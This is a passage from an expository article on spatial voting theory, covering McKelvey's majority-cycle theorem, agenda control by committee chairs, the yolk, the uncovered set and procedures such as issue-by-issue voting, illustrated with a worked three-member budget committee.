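A version of the formula also covers voters who are spread unevenly, if their density is concave over a bounded convex region. Concave means that the density halfway between any two points is at least the average of the densities at those points. If the density is drawn as the height of a solid standing on the region, the solid is convex and has d + 1 dimensions, and its volume above any area equals the share of voters there. The formula therefore holds with d + 1 in place of d.

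| Dimensions | Greenberg's threshold, any distribution | Even spread | Concave density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 55.6% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% | 57.8% |
| 3 | 75% | 57.8% | 59.0% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 61.4% | 61.6% |
| Limit | 100% | 63.2% | 63.2% |

The last two columns give the largest share of the vote any rival can win against the mean. On a line, the median does better than the mean, since no rival can win more than 50% against it, whatever the density.

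Crès and Ünver state the condition more generally, in terms of a σ-concave density, which becomes concave when raised to the power σ. For positive σ, the formula holds with d + 1/σ in place of d. A smaller σ allows more uneven electorates but raises the threshold, which still never exceeds 63.2%. More recent work, such as *Grünbaum's inequality for Gaussian and convex probability measures* (2025), extends inequalities of this type to wider families of distributions.

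These conditions rule out an electorate with two separate camps, because the density would dip between them. They also apply only to a population too large for individual voters to matter. In the three-member committee, a 64% majority still requires only two votes, so the core is still empty. Miller's polarised example shows that the conditions, though sufficient, are not necessary.

Crès and Ünver offer a different reason why moderate majorities may be enough. They start from Greenberg's worst case, with one voter at each corner of a figure in n dimensions, and assume that candidates can only offer platforms along a few ideological dimensions. Voters then compare platforms as if their ideal points had moved to the nearest position that a candidate could take. If the ideological dimensions point in random directions, these new ideal points become symmetric around their mean as the number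 of issues grows, and the mean almost surely withstands every simple majority. This result depends heavily on the randomness. Parties usually choose ideological packages with existing divisions among voters in mind, and such packages could preserve the asymmetry that random ones would average out.

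## Majority cycles and control of the agenda

If a committee's core is empty, some majority always wants to replace the current policy. McKelvey (1976) proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that these replacements can lead far from the members' ideal points. Suppose an odd number of voters have Euclidean preferences in two or more dimensions and the core is empty. Then for any policies x and y, there is a finite chain of policies from x to y in which each policy beats the one before it by majority vote. This holds even if every voter prefers x to y. Since another chain leads back from y to x, every policy in the space belongs to a single majority cycle.

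### Around the triangle in five votes

A policy off a median line loses to the nearest point on that line. By the same bisector argument, it also loses to points farther along the same perpendicular, up to its mirror image across the line. Voters on the line are indifferent between the policy and its mirror image, so a proposer must stop just short of the mirror image.

For the committee of A (0, 0), B (4, 0) and C (0, 3), the three sides of the triangle are median lines. Reflecting (1, 1) across BC, AB, AC and BC again, in turn, gives (2.2, 2.6), (2.2, −2.6), (−2.2, −2.6) and (4.76, 6.68). The policies in the table stop slightly short of these points.

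| Policy | Squared distance from A | from B | from C | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 10 | 5 | starting policy |
| (2.19, 2.59) | 11.50 | 9.98 | 4.96 | B, C |
| (2.19, −2.58) | 11.45 | 9.93 | 35.93 | A, B |
| (−2.18, −2.58) | 11.41 | 44.85 | 35.89 | A, C |
| (4.74, 6.64) | 66.56 | 44.64 | 35.72 | B, C |

Each policy beats the one above it by two votes to one. The last policy spends more on both roads and parks than any member wants, and all three members are much closer to the starting policy, (1, 1). A fifth vote to return to (1, 1) would therefore be unanimous and would complete the cycle.

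A chair can exploit this. Suppose A controls the agenda and wants (0, 0). In a direct vote, (0, 0) loses to (1, 1) because B and C are closer to (1, 1). But A can first propose (2.19, 2.59), which passes with the votes of B and C, then (2.19, −2.58), which passes with the votes of A and B, and finally (0, 0), which passes with the votes of A and C. B and C each voted for two of the three changes, and both end up worse off than at the start.

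### Why every policy is within reach

Miller's geometric proof for two dimensions works the same way for any odd number of voters without a core. Any two median lines cross at a point. Because that point is not in the core, a third median line misses it, and the three lines enclose a triangle. Let c be the centre of the triangle's inscribed circle and ρ its radius. For the committee, c is (1, 1) and ρ is 1.

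Reflection can always take a policy further from c. No point lies outside all three sides of a triangle at once, so any policy x is on the same side as c of at least one of the lines. If x is at distance s from that line, its mirror image is further from c than x is, and the squared distance to c grows by

(s + ρ)² − (s − ρ)² = 4sρ.

The distances from x to the three lines, counted as negative on the outer side and weighted by the lengths of the corresponding sides of the triangle, average ρ, so we can always choose a line for which s is at least ρ. Each reflection can therefore add at least 4ρ² to the squared distance from c. Stopping just short of the mirror image reduces this gain by as little as we like, so repeated votes can move the policy as far from c as we like.

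Once the chain has moved far enough away, the committee will accept any target. Suppose all the ideal points lie within a distance R of c, and the target y is at distance D from c. When the chain reaches a policy u more than D + 2R from c, every voter is at most D + R from y and more than D + R from u, so everyone votes for y. The starting policy can be the target, as in the committee's cycle. The argument is similar with more issues, but in three dimensions, for example, it uses four median planes.

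The proof is constructive, so an agenda setter can use it to work out which proposals to make. Palfrey's memoir of his colleague, *Richard Drummond McKelvey*, describes the proof as a recipe for manipulating a committee.

*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result beyond circular indifference curves. It required only that each voter have a continuous utility function and that no two voters' preferences coincide in any small region. Under these assumptions, majority cycles can generally be expected to include virtually every policy, and exceptions require extremely restrictive conditions on the boundary of the cycling region. The theorem also covers other rules under which exactly one of any two opposing camps can impose its choice, such as weighted voting without ties. It does not cover supermajority rules, under which a large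 enough minority can block a change but cannot impose one.

When majorities disagree, one way to choose a policy is to accept only policies that a chain of majority votes can reach from every other policy. On a line with an odd number of voters, only the median voter's ideal policy qualifies, but in several dimensions nearly every policy does, so McKelvey concluded that the method was of little use.

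### Schofield's continuous paths

Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem gives conditions under which a committee can change policy along a continuous path, with a majority supporting each further movement. It assumes that preferences are smooth, though not necessarily Euclidean. Writers often refer to a single "McKelvey–Schofield chaos theorem", but Miller points out that McKelvey's chain depends on jumps across median lines.

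Suppose the committee moves policy gradually from (1, 1) towards (2.19, 2.59). B and C both gain until the policy reaches (1.6, 1.8), which lies on the line between their ideal points, 3 from B and 2 from C. They oppose any further movement in this direction because it takes the policy away from both of them. In a single vote between (1, 1) and (2.19, 2.59), however, they accept (2.19, 2.59), which is about 3.16 from B and 2.23 from C, because (1, 1) is slightly further from each of them.

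Other majorities can still push the policy in other directions from (1.6, 1.8). But Miller notes that in two dimensions a continuous path remains essentially within the Pareto set, so small amendments cannot take a committee with two issues to every possible policy. Schofield's 1986 results suggest that two dimensions are a special case. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller 1989) suggests, without proving it, that limiting the size of each change is enough to block outward movement at some distance from the centre in two dimensions but not in more.

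### Can anything happen?

McKelvey's theorem guarantees that a chain of winning proposals exists, and some political scientists concluded from this that "anything can happen" under majority rule. But a chair who wants to use such a chain must also meet several practical conditions, most of which McKelvey recognised in 1976.

The chair must know the members' ideal points precisely. Suppose C's ideal point is really (0, 2.9), so that C wants 100,000 dollars less for parks than A believes. C's squared distance is then 4.61 from (1, 1) and 4.89 from (2.19, 2.59), so C votes against A's first proposal, which fails by two votes to one. A could allow for such errors by proposing smaller changes, but the chain would then need more steps.

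For A's agenda to work, members must also vote for tiny improvements. The proposal (2.19, 2.59) is only about 0.0025 closer to B than (1, 1) is, or 2,500 dollars on a gap of more than three million. If B and C each insisted on a gain of at least 100,000 dollars, A's first proposal could be at most about 1.6 from (1, 1) in that direction, instead of almost 2.

The proof also assumes that members vote sincerely between the two policies before them. This is reasonable if the chair reveals each proposal only after the previous vote, since members cannot foresee the final outcome. If A announced all three proposals in advance, B and C could see that accepting the first would lead to (0, 0), and both would do better by rejecting it. Legislatures can also limit the chair's power through procedure, for example by voting on the existing policy last.

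Finally, the chair needs unlimited freedom to make proposals. In the committee's chain, total spending on roads and parks goes from 2 million dollars above last year's level to 4.78 million above it, then to 0.39 million below, 4.76 million below and 11.38 million above. Feld and colleagues show that moving outwards quickly requires such large swings, because the most distant policies that beat the current one lie on the far side of the centre. If the median lines almost meet, each vote also moves the outcome outwards very little, so reaching an extreme outcome may take an impractical number of votes.

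Before McKelvey proved his theorem, the economist Gordon Tullock argued in *The General Irrelevance of the General Impossibility Theorem* (Tullock, 1967) that majority cycles were unimportant in practice. He was responding to Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a few reasonable conditions unless one voter dictates the result. Majority rule fails because it can cycle. Miller credits Tullock with the early insight that the median lines typically pass through a fairly small central region, although they rarely meet at a single point.

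McKelvey's theorem places no limit on the number of votes, so it does not refute this argument. The three-member committee is also unusually easy to manipulate. Feld and colleagues expect the central region to be small relative to the spread of ideal points when there are more voters. Tullock's reply is therefore much stronger for a legislature of several hundred members than for a committee of three.

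Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, questioned the assumption that politics is predictable only if there is an equilibrium. In one of their examples, four voters choose among five options. Four of these form a cycle where each beats the next by three votes to one. The fifth ties with all the others, so it is the only option in the core. A committee that starts with one of the other four will never adopt the fifth by majority vote. Whether a committee reaches an equilibrium thus depends on the starting point and the rules for making proposals, so we have to study these whether or not a core exists.

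Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, distinguishes two meanings of "cycle". One is a pattern of preferences in which, for each policy in a set, a majority prefers some other policy. The other is a process in which a committee adopts one policy after another and eventually returns to the first. McKelvey's theorem establishes the pattern and shows that the process is possible. A committee may stop after adopting a policy because members are tired or nobody makes another proposal, even though a majority still prefers something else.

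### Riker's case against the will of the people

William Riker, who founded the school in which McKelvey trained, believed that the results had large consequences for democracy. In *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (Riker, 1980), he argued that political scientists had to study institutions as well as tastes, since tastes alone seldom produce an equilibrium. His 1982 book *Liberalism Against Populism* attacked the idea that elections reveal a popular will that governments ought to carry out. According to the reconstruction in *Can Populism Be Defended?* (Dowding, 2006), Riker argued that different reasonable voting methods can produce different winners from the same preferences, and that nothing shows which of them represents the people's will. He also argued that even if everyone agreed on a method, an agenda setter or strategic voters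 might have manipulated the result. Riker therefore defended only a "liberal" view of democracy, in which the purpose of elections is to let voters remove officials.

Gerry Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) is the most detailed reply. Mackie re-examined the historical cases in which Riker and his followers claimed that a politician had manipulated the agenda, and argued that in each one the manipulation either did not happen or was supported by very weak evidence. He also found a tension in Riker's position. To show that someone manipulated a vote, a historian has to know what the voters really preferred, but Riker held that votes cannot reveal this. Dowding considers the rarity of successful manipulation Mackie's strongest argument, but thinks strategic voting may be much more common.

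Mackie's evidence weakens the claim that agenda setters routinely decide outcomes, but it does not show that there is usually a policy that would beat every alternative in a majority vote. Ingham argues that Mackie confuses the two kinds of cycle when he cites stable outcomes in laboratory committees against the theorems, because the experimenters deliberately gave their subjects preferences without a Condorcet winner. Legislators dividing a budget among several uses probably also have preferences without a Condorcet winner. So Riker was right that there is often no single policy that "the majority wants".

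Ingham denies that this supports Riker's liberalism. He imagines a country where anyone may run for office, but all the candidates come from one privileged class and favour the same unpopular policies. Voters can remove any official, but the replacement will favour those policies too. Riker's definition would count this country as a democracy, and he could not explain what is missing without some idea of what voters want. Ingham argues that citizens who vote directly on laws do control policy, because a majority can block any law, whether or not a popular will exists. But the example of A's chairmanship suggests that this veto may not be enough. B and C could have blocked every proposal, yet they ended up with a policy they both liked less than the original, because A decided what they would vote on and when.

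## How far majority rule can stray from the centre

A's agenda worked because successive majorities accepted policies further from where the committee had started. How far a single vote can move policy outwards depends on how close the median lines come to meeting at one point. The yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line, measures this. In three or more dimensions, it is the smallest ball that touches or crosses every median hyperplane. Feld and colleagues recount that John Ferejohn, McKelvey and Edward Packel introduced the yolk in 1984 and that McKelvey later named it.

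For the committee of A (0, 0), B (4, 0) and C (0, 3), the yolk must touch all three sides of the triangle, because the sides are median lines. The weighted average of any point's distances from the three sides is 1, as in Miller's proof of McKelvey's theorem, so every point is at least 1 away from one of them. Only (1, 1) is exactly 1 away from all three, so the smallest circle that touches every side is the inscribed circle, with centre (1, 1) and radius r = 1, or one million dollars. Every other median line runs from a corner across the triangle and so crosses this circle too, which makes it the yolk.

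If all median lines meet at one point, r is zero and the yolk is the core. Otherwise the yolk's centre, (1, 1) here, is a kind of median for several dimensions, and it generally differs from the mean, (1.33, 1), and the geometric median, (0.70, 0.75). Feld and Grofman's *The half win set and geometry of spatial voting* shows that the centre is also the policy whose win set extends the shortest distance. A win set ends at the policy's mirror images across the median lines, so every policy that beats (1, 1) lies within 2r of it.

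### Two radii per vote

A similar limit holds for every starting point. A policy beats every policy that is more than 2r further from the yolk's centre than it is. Suppose x is at distance s from the centre and y is at a greater distance t. The perpendicular bisector between x and y is then at a distance of

(t² − s²) / (2|x − y|)

from the centre, which lies on x's side of it. Since |x − y| is at most s + t, this distance is at least (t − s)/2, which exceeds r when t is greater than s + 2r. The median line parallel to the bisector passes within r of the centre, so it also lies on x's side. A majority of ideal points lie on that median line or beyond it, and all of these voters prefer x.

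The four votes in the committee's chain stay within this limit. The distances from (1, 1) are 0, 1.99, 3.77, 4.79 and 6.77, so no vote adds more than 2. The exact mirror images are at 2.00, 3.79, 4.82 and 6.81. Any agenda would need at least four votes to take the committee from (1, 1) to a point more than 6 away.

The yolk also shows that majority rule need not change much when the core disappears. In the symmetric committee of five, moving one ideal point from (0, −1) to (0.2, −1) leaves no unbeaten policy but raises the yolk's radius only from zero to about 0.075. A majority still prefers the more central of two policies whenever their distances from the yolk's centre differ by more than about 0.15, or 150,000 dollars. McKelvey's theorem applies to this committee, but a chain of votes from the centre to a policy three million dollars away would need at least 20 steps. If the ideal point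 had moved by 200 dollars instead of 200,000, the radius would be about 75 dollars and the chain would need at least 20,000 steps. Miller therefore treats Plott symmetry as a limiting case rather than the only alternative to chaos.

### Covering

When majority preferences cycle, almost every policy loses to some other policy, but some policies are weaker than others. A policy x covers y if x beats y and every policy that y beats. Anything that beats x then also beats y, so the win set of x lies inside the win set of y.

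In the committee, (1, 1) covers B's ideal point, (4, 0). A and C both prefer (1, 1) to (4, 0), and they also prefer every policy that beats (1, 1) to (4, 0). The policies that beat (1, 1) form three lobes with tips at (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (2.2, 2.6). They all lie within 3.41 of A and 4.13 of C, while (4, 0) is 4 from A and 5 from C.

One policy covers another if it beats that policy and everything that policy beats. The uncovered set contains the policies that no other policy covers. Each of them can beat any other policy either directly or through one intermediate policy. If y could not beat z in either way, z would beat y and everything that y beats, so z would cover y. (This ignores ties, which with an odd number of voters occur only at the edges of win sets.) The uncovered set lies within the Pareto set, because if everyone prefers x to y, any majority that prefers y to w also prefers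 x to w, so x covers y.

Miller proposed the uncovered set in 1980 for finite lists of options. McKelvey (1986) applied it to the spatial model in *Covering, Dominance, and Institution-Free Properties of Social Choice* and showed that it contains the equilibrium outcomes of three different institutions, including two-candidate competition in a large electorate and cooperation in small committees. The choice of institution may therefore matter less than the cycling theorems suggest. Later experiments with laboratory committees lend the uncovered set some support.

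McKelvey's bound on the size of the uncovered set comes from applying the 2r limit twice. Suppose y is more than 4r further from the yolk's centre than x is. Any policy that y beats is at most 2r closer to the centre than y. That policy is still more than 2r further out than x, so x beats it. Since x also beats y, x covers y. The centre therefore covers every policy more than 4r away from it, so the uncovered set lies within 4r of the centre.

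This bound is loose. In the committee, a circle of radius 4 around (1, 1) contains the whole triangle, so it rules out nothing beyond what the Pareto set already does, even though (1, 1) covers B's corner, as we have already seen. In *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and colleagues (1987) reduced the bound to 3.7r by calculating the maximum and minimum distances a win set can extend in each direction. They found that a policy 0.4r from the centre always covers a policy 3.7r from the centre on the opposite side.

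They also show that no circle smaller than the yolk can enclose the uncovered set. Any policy off a median line loses to one on it. On the line itself, the median of the voters' favourite points beats every other point, by the median voter theorem. This median therefore beats every other policy directly or beats one that does, so it is uncovered. (On the line through A and C, A's and B's favourite points are both (0, 0), so A's ideal point is the median and is uncovered.) Any circle that encloses the uncovered set thus meets every median line, and the yolk is the smallest circle that does.

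Richard Hartley and Marc Kilgour worked out the exact shape of the uncovered set for three voters. If the ideal points form an equilateral triangle, the whole triangle is uncovered. Otherwise the uncovered set leaves out an area near the one or two most extreme ideal points.

For larger committees, *In Search of the Uncovered Set* (Miller 2006) used the computer program CyberSenate to approximate the uncovered set for many arrangements of ideal points. The set's edge was usually about 2r to 2.5r from the yolk's centre, or about 3r when most ideal points were near the edge of the Pareto set. These distances are a pattern in Miller's examples, not a theorem. The policies that the centre fails to cover form a compact core with spikes, some of which reach almost 4r. Other policies near the centre leave similar cores uncovered, but with spikes in other directions. An uncovered policy must not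 be covered by any of these central policies, so only the shared core remains.

Schofield's heart is a related set that concerns small changes. It contains every policy inside a triangle formed by three median lines. At such a policy, for each line, a majority favours a small move towards it, and the directions of these moves surround the policy. In the committee, the heart is the whole triangle. It includes (3.9, 0.05), even though (1, 1) covers that policy, because the heart depends only on comparisons with nearby policies, whereas covering can depend on distant ones.

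### Large electorates and divided ones

All these bounds are multiples of the yolk's radius, r, so they restrict outcomes only if the yolk is small relative to the spread of ideal points. Tullock's belief that cycles hardly matter in large electorates amounts to a claim that such electorates have relatively small yolks.

Tovey (2010), in *The almost surely shrinking yolk*, proved a version of this claim for voters drawn at random from a centred distribution, meaning one with a point such that every line through it has half of the probability on either side. Under a strict form of this condition, the radius of the sample's yolk almost surely approaches zero as the number of voters grows. A two-dimensional bell curve and an evenly filled square are centred, but a large electorate drawn from an evenly filled triangle, which is not centred, keeps a yolk of noticeable size.

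The theorem does not specify how quickly the yolk shrinks, so researchers have used simulations. *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games* (Miller and Godfrey, 2008) reviews samples that David Koehler and Simon Hug drew from a square with sides of 10. The average yolk radius was 0.66 with 25 voters, 0.44 with 75 and about 0.175 with 701 to 1,001. Miller drew his own samples from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension. With fewer than about nine voters, the yolk did not shrink reliably. The expected radius was about 0.11 with 101 voters, as in the US Senate with its presiding officer, and slightly under 0.05 with 435, as in the House of Representatives.

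Miller infers that for large electorates the radius falls with the square root of the number of voters, like ordinary sampling error, so quadrupling the number of voters halves it. His figures for 101 and 435 voters fit this law well. The earlier averages fall more slowly, from 0.44 with 75 voters to 0.175 with 850, when under the law the radius would have fallen to about 0.13.

Either way, the yolk of a large, evenly scattered legislature is tiny. With 435 members, the uncovered set would have a radius of about 0.12 standard deviations and fill about 0.2% of a circle with a radius of three standard deviations around the centre. An agenda setter would need at least 30 successive votes to move policy from the centre to the edge of that circle, since each vote can move it at most 0.1 standard deviations farther out.

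Ideal points in real legislatures are not evenly scattered, however. Miller's polarised example, with 218 ideal points clustered on the left and 217 on the right, resembles estimates for the modern House. Most median lines run from one cluster to the other and cross in a small area midway between them, forming a bow tie. But a vertical line through the innermost member of the larger cluster has 217 members on each side, so it is also a median line. Because the yolk must touch this line as well as the others, it is much larger than in an even scatter and sits against the inner edge of the majority's cluster. If one member crossed from the left cluster to the right, the yolk would move to the right cluster's inner edge.

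The same thing happens on a line, where the median of two nearly equal camps is the most moderate member of the larger one. A small yolk therefore does not guarantee a compromise between parties. In a polarised chamber, "the centre" may lie within the majority party.

Miller also looked at ideal points for the House elected in 1998, which William Bianco, Ivan Jeliazkov and Itai Sened had plotted. Measuring the printed figure with a ruler, he found that the yolk filled about 1.2% of the Pareto set, roughly 45 times the share he would expect if the ideal points were drawn from a bell curve. The uncovered set filled about 5%. It was larger between 1949 and 1970, when southern Democrats voted somewhat like a third party. When there are three blocs and none has a majority, many median lines pass through two blocs and miss the third, as the sides of the triangle do in the three-member committee.

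### Computing the yolk

There are infinitely many median lines, so a computer cannot check them all. McKelvey proposed using only the limiting median lines, the finitely many that pass through at least two ideal points. The requirement that a circle intersect each of these lines is linear in the circle's centre and radius, so finding the smallest such circle is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The solution is called the LP yolk.

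Richard Stone and Craig Tovey showed in 1992 that the LP yolk can be smaller than the yolk. Hu and Bailey (2024) give a version of their example with six ideal points, at (1, 0), (−1, 0) and the four corners (±2, ±0.1). The vertical lines through (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are median lines, so the yolk's radius must be at least 1. But the linear program leaves these lines out because each passes through only one ideal point. The limiting median lines, which it does include, all pass within 0.1 of the origin, and the LP yolk's radius is just under 0.1. As the corners move closer to the horizontal axis, the LP yolk's radius approaches zero, while the yolk's remains at least 1.

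Hu and Bailey prove that in the plane, with an odd number of voters, the LP yolk's radius is at least half the true yolk's radius, but its centre can be arbitrarily many yolk radii from the true centre. In their example, two median lines form a long, narrow wedge, and both circles touch its sides. A circle of half the radius has its centre half as far from the tip, so as the wedge narrows, the distance between the centres grows without limit relative to the radius. With an even number of voters, or in three or more dimensions, even the radius has no such guarantee.

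McKelvey and Tovey proved that the LP yolk converges to the true yolk as random samples in the plane grow. The approximation is thus least reliable for small committees, the standard examples in the theory. The simulations above depend on it only partly, because CyberSenate searches for median lines that the LP yolk misses and corrects the radius. Miller and Godfrey report that these corrections are small when the number of voters is odd.

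Tovey gave the first exact algorithm for the yolk whose running time grows as a power of the number of voters when the number of dimensions is fixed. In two dimensions, that power is about four, and later work reduced it to slightly more than 4/3. *Computing the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games without Computing Median Lines* (Gudmundsson and Wong, 2019) gives a method that approximates the yolk as closely as desired, in time that grows slightly faster than the number of voters.

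Their method starts with a test for whether a given circle reaches every median line. It rolls a tangent line once around the circle and counts the ideal points on the line's far side. The circle passes if the count is always below n/2. In the committee, a circle of radius 0.9 around (1, 1) fails, because A and B both lie below its lowest tangent. To make the test easier to handle, the algorithm replaces the circle with a many-sided polygon and searches for the smallest one that passes.

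### Votes on who may vote

In *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games*, Lageschulte and Nishimura (2026) model a group whose members vote on who should belong to it. They assume that a group's decisions end up at the centre of its yolk, so each member votes for whichever membership, present or proposed, puts that centre closer to their own ideal point. On a line, if the outcome is the median, no change of membership can win, because no policy beats the median.

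A second issue can make membership unstable. Suppose a group has two members with ideal points (−4, 0) and (4, 0), and a newcomer joins with ideal point (0, 3), neutral on the old issue but keen on a new one. The yolk's centre, taken here as the outcome, moves from (0, 0) to (0, 1.33). This is further from both original members, so they vote to expel the newcomer.

A newcomer at (4, 3) would be safer. The centre would be about (2.77, 1.23), which the member at (4, 0) much prefers to (0, 0). But the newcomer and the member at (4, 0) would then both gain by expelling the one at (−4, 0), because the outcome would move to (4, 1.5). Lageschulte and Nishimura also find in larger groups that people who raise a new issue must ally with one side of the old one to keep their place, and that their arrival can put members at the extremes at risk. They suggest that scientists who raise an urgent issue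 from a neutral position may struggle to keep their place for this reason, though they acknowledge that real scientists may also persuade people, which the model does not allow.

The instability does not depend on the yolk. Lageschulte and Nishimura construct a group of 27 members in the plane, with seven at each corner of an equilateral triangle and six others on or inside it. Whatever policy the group's rule selects, a majority prefers the ideal point of one of those six, and so would vote to make that member the only voter. This holds for any rule that selects the members' ideal point when they all share one.

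Votes on membership can also cycle. With the yolk's centre as the outcome, Lageschulte and Nishimura find three electorates of 13 members in the plane, each of which would vote seven to six to hand power to the next. In three dimensions, they build cycles of any length. They space the electorates' outcomes evenly around a circle and give each electorate three members, whose ideal points form an equilateral triangle centred on its outcome. One of these points is directly above the previous electorate's outcome, and another is directly below it. The two members with these ideal points are about 1.73 times the gap between neighbouring outcomes from the previous electorate's outcome, but twice that gap from their own electorate's, so they vote to give the previous electorate control even though they lose their own votes.

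These are constructed examples, and the paper does not estimate how often such cycles would arise. They also depend on members looking only one vote ahead. In a two-electorate cycle that Lageschulte and Nishimura describe, members who cared enough about later votes would prefer to merge the two groups.

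## Committee procedures and laboratory committees

When a committee has no core, its final policy depends partly on who may propose what, and in which order. The yolk limits how far one majority vote can move a policy, but it does not determine where the committee ends up. Some procedures produce a definite outcome even though every policy would lose a majority vote to some other policy.

### Voting one issue at a time

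Suppose committee members A, B and C want budgets for roads and parks of (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3), and must vote on the two separately, so that no proposal can change both. The median is zero for roads (0, 4, 0) and for parks (0, 0, 3), so the committee adopts (0, 0). With Euclidean preferences, the parks budget a member wants is the same whatever happens to roads. The order of the votes therefore makes no difference, and nobody can gain by voting insincerely on the first issue to influence the second. Gerald Kramer analysed this kind of voting in 1972.

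B and C each lose the vote on the one budget they want to raise, but both would gain from a package that raised the two budgets together. The policy (1.44, 1.92) is the point closest to A on the line between their ideal points. It is 3.2 from B and 1.8 from C, while (0, 0) is 4 from B and 3 from C, so the package beats (0, 0) by two votes to one. The committee adopts (0, 0) only because its rules don't allow this proposal.

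The result also depends on how the committee defines its issues. It could vote on total spending and then on the difference between the two budgets (roads minus parks), which amounts to turning the axes by 45 degrees. The members' preferred totals are 0, 4 and 3, with a median of 3, and their preferred differences are 0, 4 and −3, with a median of 0. With the same ideal points, the outcome is now (1.5, 1.5).

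The yolk's size limits how much the choice of axes can change the outcome. With an odd number of voters, the outcome is the point where two median lines cross at right angles. Each line passes within r of the yolk's centre, so the outcome is at most √2 × r from it. In this committee r is 1, and (0, 0) lies exactly √2 from the centre. In a large legislature with a tiny yolk, redefining the issues would barely change the outcome.

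Shepsle's (1979) *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* generalised the idea as structure-induced equilibrium, in which no proposal the rules allow can defeat the current policy, although a forbidden one might. Shepsle considered three kinds of rule: a division of labour among subcommittees, a division of subjects among them, and control over amendments.

Suppose only B may reopen the roads budget and only C the parks budget, but the whole committee may then amend the figure freely. If B reopened the roads budget, the others would cut it to zero. B prefers 4, and 8 is as far from 4 as 0 is, so B leaves any figure between 0 and 8 unchanged. For the same reason, C leaves any parks figure between 0 and 6 unchanged. Every policy in that rectangle is therefore stable. The committee no longer cycles, but it may be stuck with a budget that a majority would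 like to change.

### A single proposer

Other rules give one person the sole right to make a proposal, which the committee can only accept or reject. If it rejects the proposal, a fallback, usually the status quo, takes effect. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed such take-it-or-leave-it offers in 1978, assuming a proposer who wanted the largest budget voters would approve.

The five-member committee has ideal points of 0, 1, 4, 6 and 12 million dollars of extra road spending. If the member at 12 makes the only proposal, it passes when it is closer to the median, 4, than the fallback is.

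| Fallback | Proposals that would pass | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | between 0 and 8 | just under 8 |
| 3 | between 3 and 5 | just under 5 |
| 4 | none | 4 |
| 7 | between 1 and 7 | 7 |
| 14 | between −6 and 14 | 12 |

A fallback that is worse for the median member strengthens the proposer. If rejection means no new spending, the member at 12 can get almost 8, but with a fallback of 3 that member can get only 5. In both cases the median member is barely better off than under the fallback. If the committee could amend the proposal, it would choose 4 either way.

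In two dimensions, the proposer also chooses whose vote to win. Suppose the fallback for A, B and C is (1, 1). If A proposes, the best A can get is about (0, 0.76), with C's vote. B can get about (1.41, 0) and C about (0, 1.41), both with A's vote. All three proposals are near the centre, but B's differs from each of the others by more than a million dollars on at least one budget, while A's and C's differ by only 650,000 dollars.

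### Strategic voting on a fixed agenda

When members know the whole agenda in advance, they can consider where each vote will lead. Take the earlier cycle, in which x = (0, 1) beats y = (2, 0), y beats z = (1, 2) and z beats x. Suppose the committee votes first between x and y, then between the winner and z. If everyone votes sincerely, x wins the first vote and z wins the second.

Strategic members reason backward from the last vote. If x wins the first vote, z will win the second, and if y wins the first, y will also win the second. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between z and y, and A and B prefer y. A votes for y against x, even though x is A's favourite, because a vote for x would lead to z, which A likes least.

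We can find the outcome of a longer agenda of this type by going through the policies from last to first. We mark the last one, then each earlier policy that beats all those already marked. The policy we mark last wins. In the example, we mark z, then y because it beats z, but not x because it loses to z, so y wins.

This method also shows why the outcome is uncovered. Suppose some policy v on the agenda covered the winner w, meaning that v beats w and everything that w beats. The winner beats every other marked policy, so v would beat all the marked policies and would have a mark too. But then w would beat v, a contradiction. Grofman and Godfrey (2014), in *Aspiration Models of Committee Decision Making*, credit the general result to Shepsle and Barry Weingast's work of 1984, among others. They add that strategic voting leads only to a subset of the uncovered set, the Banks set. However,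 the argument applies only to policies on the agenda, so the committee can still choose a policy that is covered by one that never comes up for a vote.

A chair can still get their preferred policy when members vote strategically. Suppose the current policy is (1, 1) and the chair, A, wants (0, 0). A announces a vote between (1, 1) and (0, 0), followed by a vote between the winner and (1, −0.9). A and B would vote for (1, −0.9) over (1, 1), but A and C would vote for (0, 0) over (1, −0.9). C prefers (1, 1) to (0, 0), but can see that if (1, 1) wins the first vote, (1, −0.9) will win the second and the parks budget will be cut. C therefore votes for (0, 0), which wins both votes.

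As chair, B could not do the same. Because (1, 1) covers B's ideal point, (4, 0), no agenda of this type that includes (1, 1) can end at (4, 0) if members vote strategically. A's method also fails if the rules put the current policy, (1, 1), last, because the outcome must then be (1, 1) or a point that beats it.

### Majorities that choose their own rules

Riker objected that procedures only shift the problem from policies to rules. If a majority can also change the rules, the losers under one procedure will try to introduce another, and preferences about procedures can cycle just like preferences about policies.

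In the three-member committee, for example, B and C would both vote to replace separate votes on roads and parks with any of the pairs of issues below. The two issues in each pair are at right angles to each other.

| First issue | Second issue | Outcome | Squared distance from A | from B | from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| roads + parks | roads − parks | (1.5, 1.5) | 4.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| roads + 3 × parks | 3 × roads − parks | (0.4, 1.2) | 1.6 | 14.4 | 3.4 |
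| 3 × roads + 4 × parks | 4 × roads − 3 × parks | (1.44, 1.92) | 5.76 | 10.24 | 3.24 |

A and C prefer the second pair to the first, B and C prefer the third to the second, and A and B prefer the first to the third. A committee that chose its issues by majority vote would therefore face a cycle again, this time over the pairs.

In a 1989 article, Shepsle treated the effects of institutions and the reasons groups have them as parts of one subject. The usual reply to Riker is that rules last longer than policies. Members who adopt a rule for many years do not know which disputes will arise or which side they will be on, so they cannot simply pick the rule that gives them the best outcome. Many bodies also require more than a bare majority to change their rules. If the committee needed all three votes to change its rule, A would block every change in the table. Such a requirement explains why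 a rule survives, but not why the committee adopted it, so Riker's objection still has some force.

The uncovered set would sidestep this dispute if it predicted outcomes under loose rules, because it depends only on what the members want.

### The Fiorina–Plott committees

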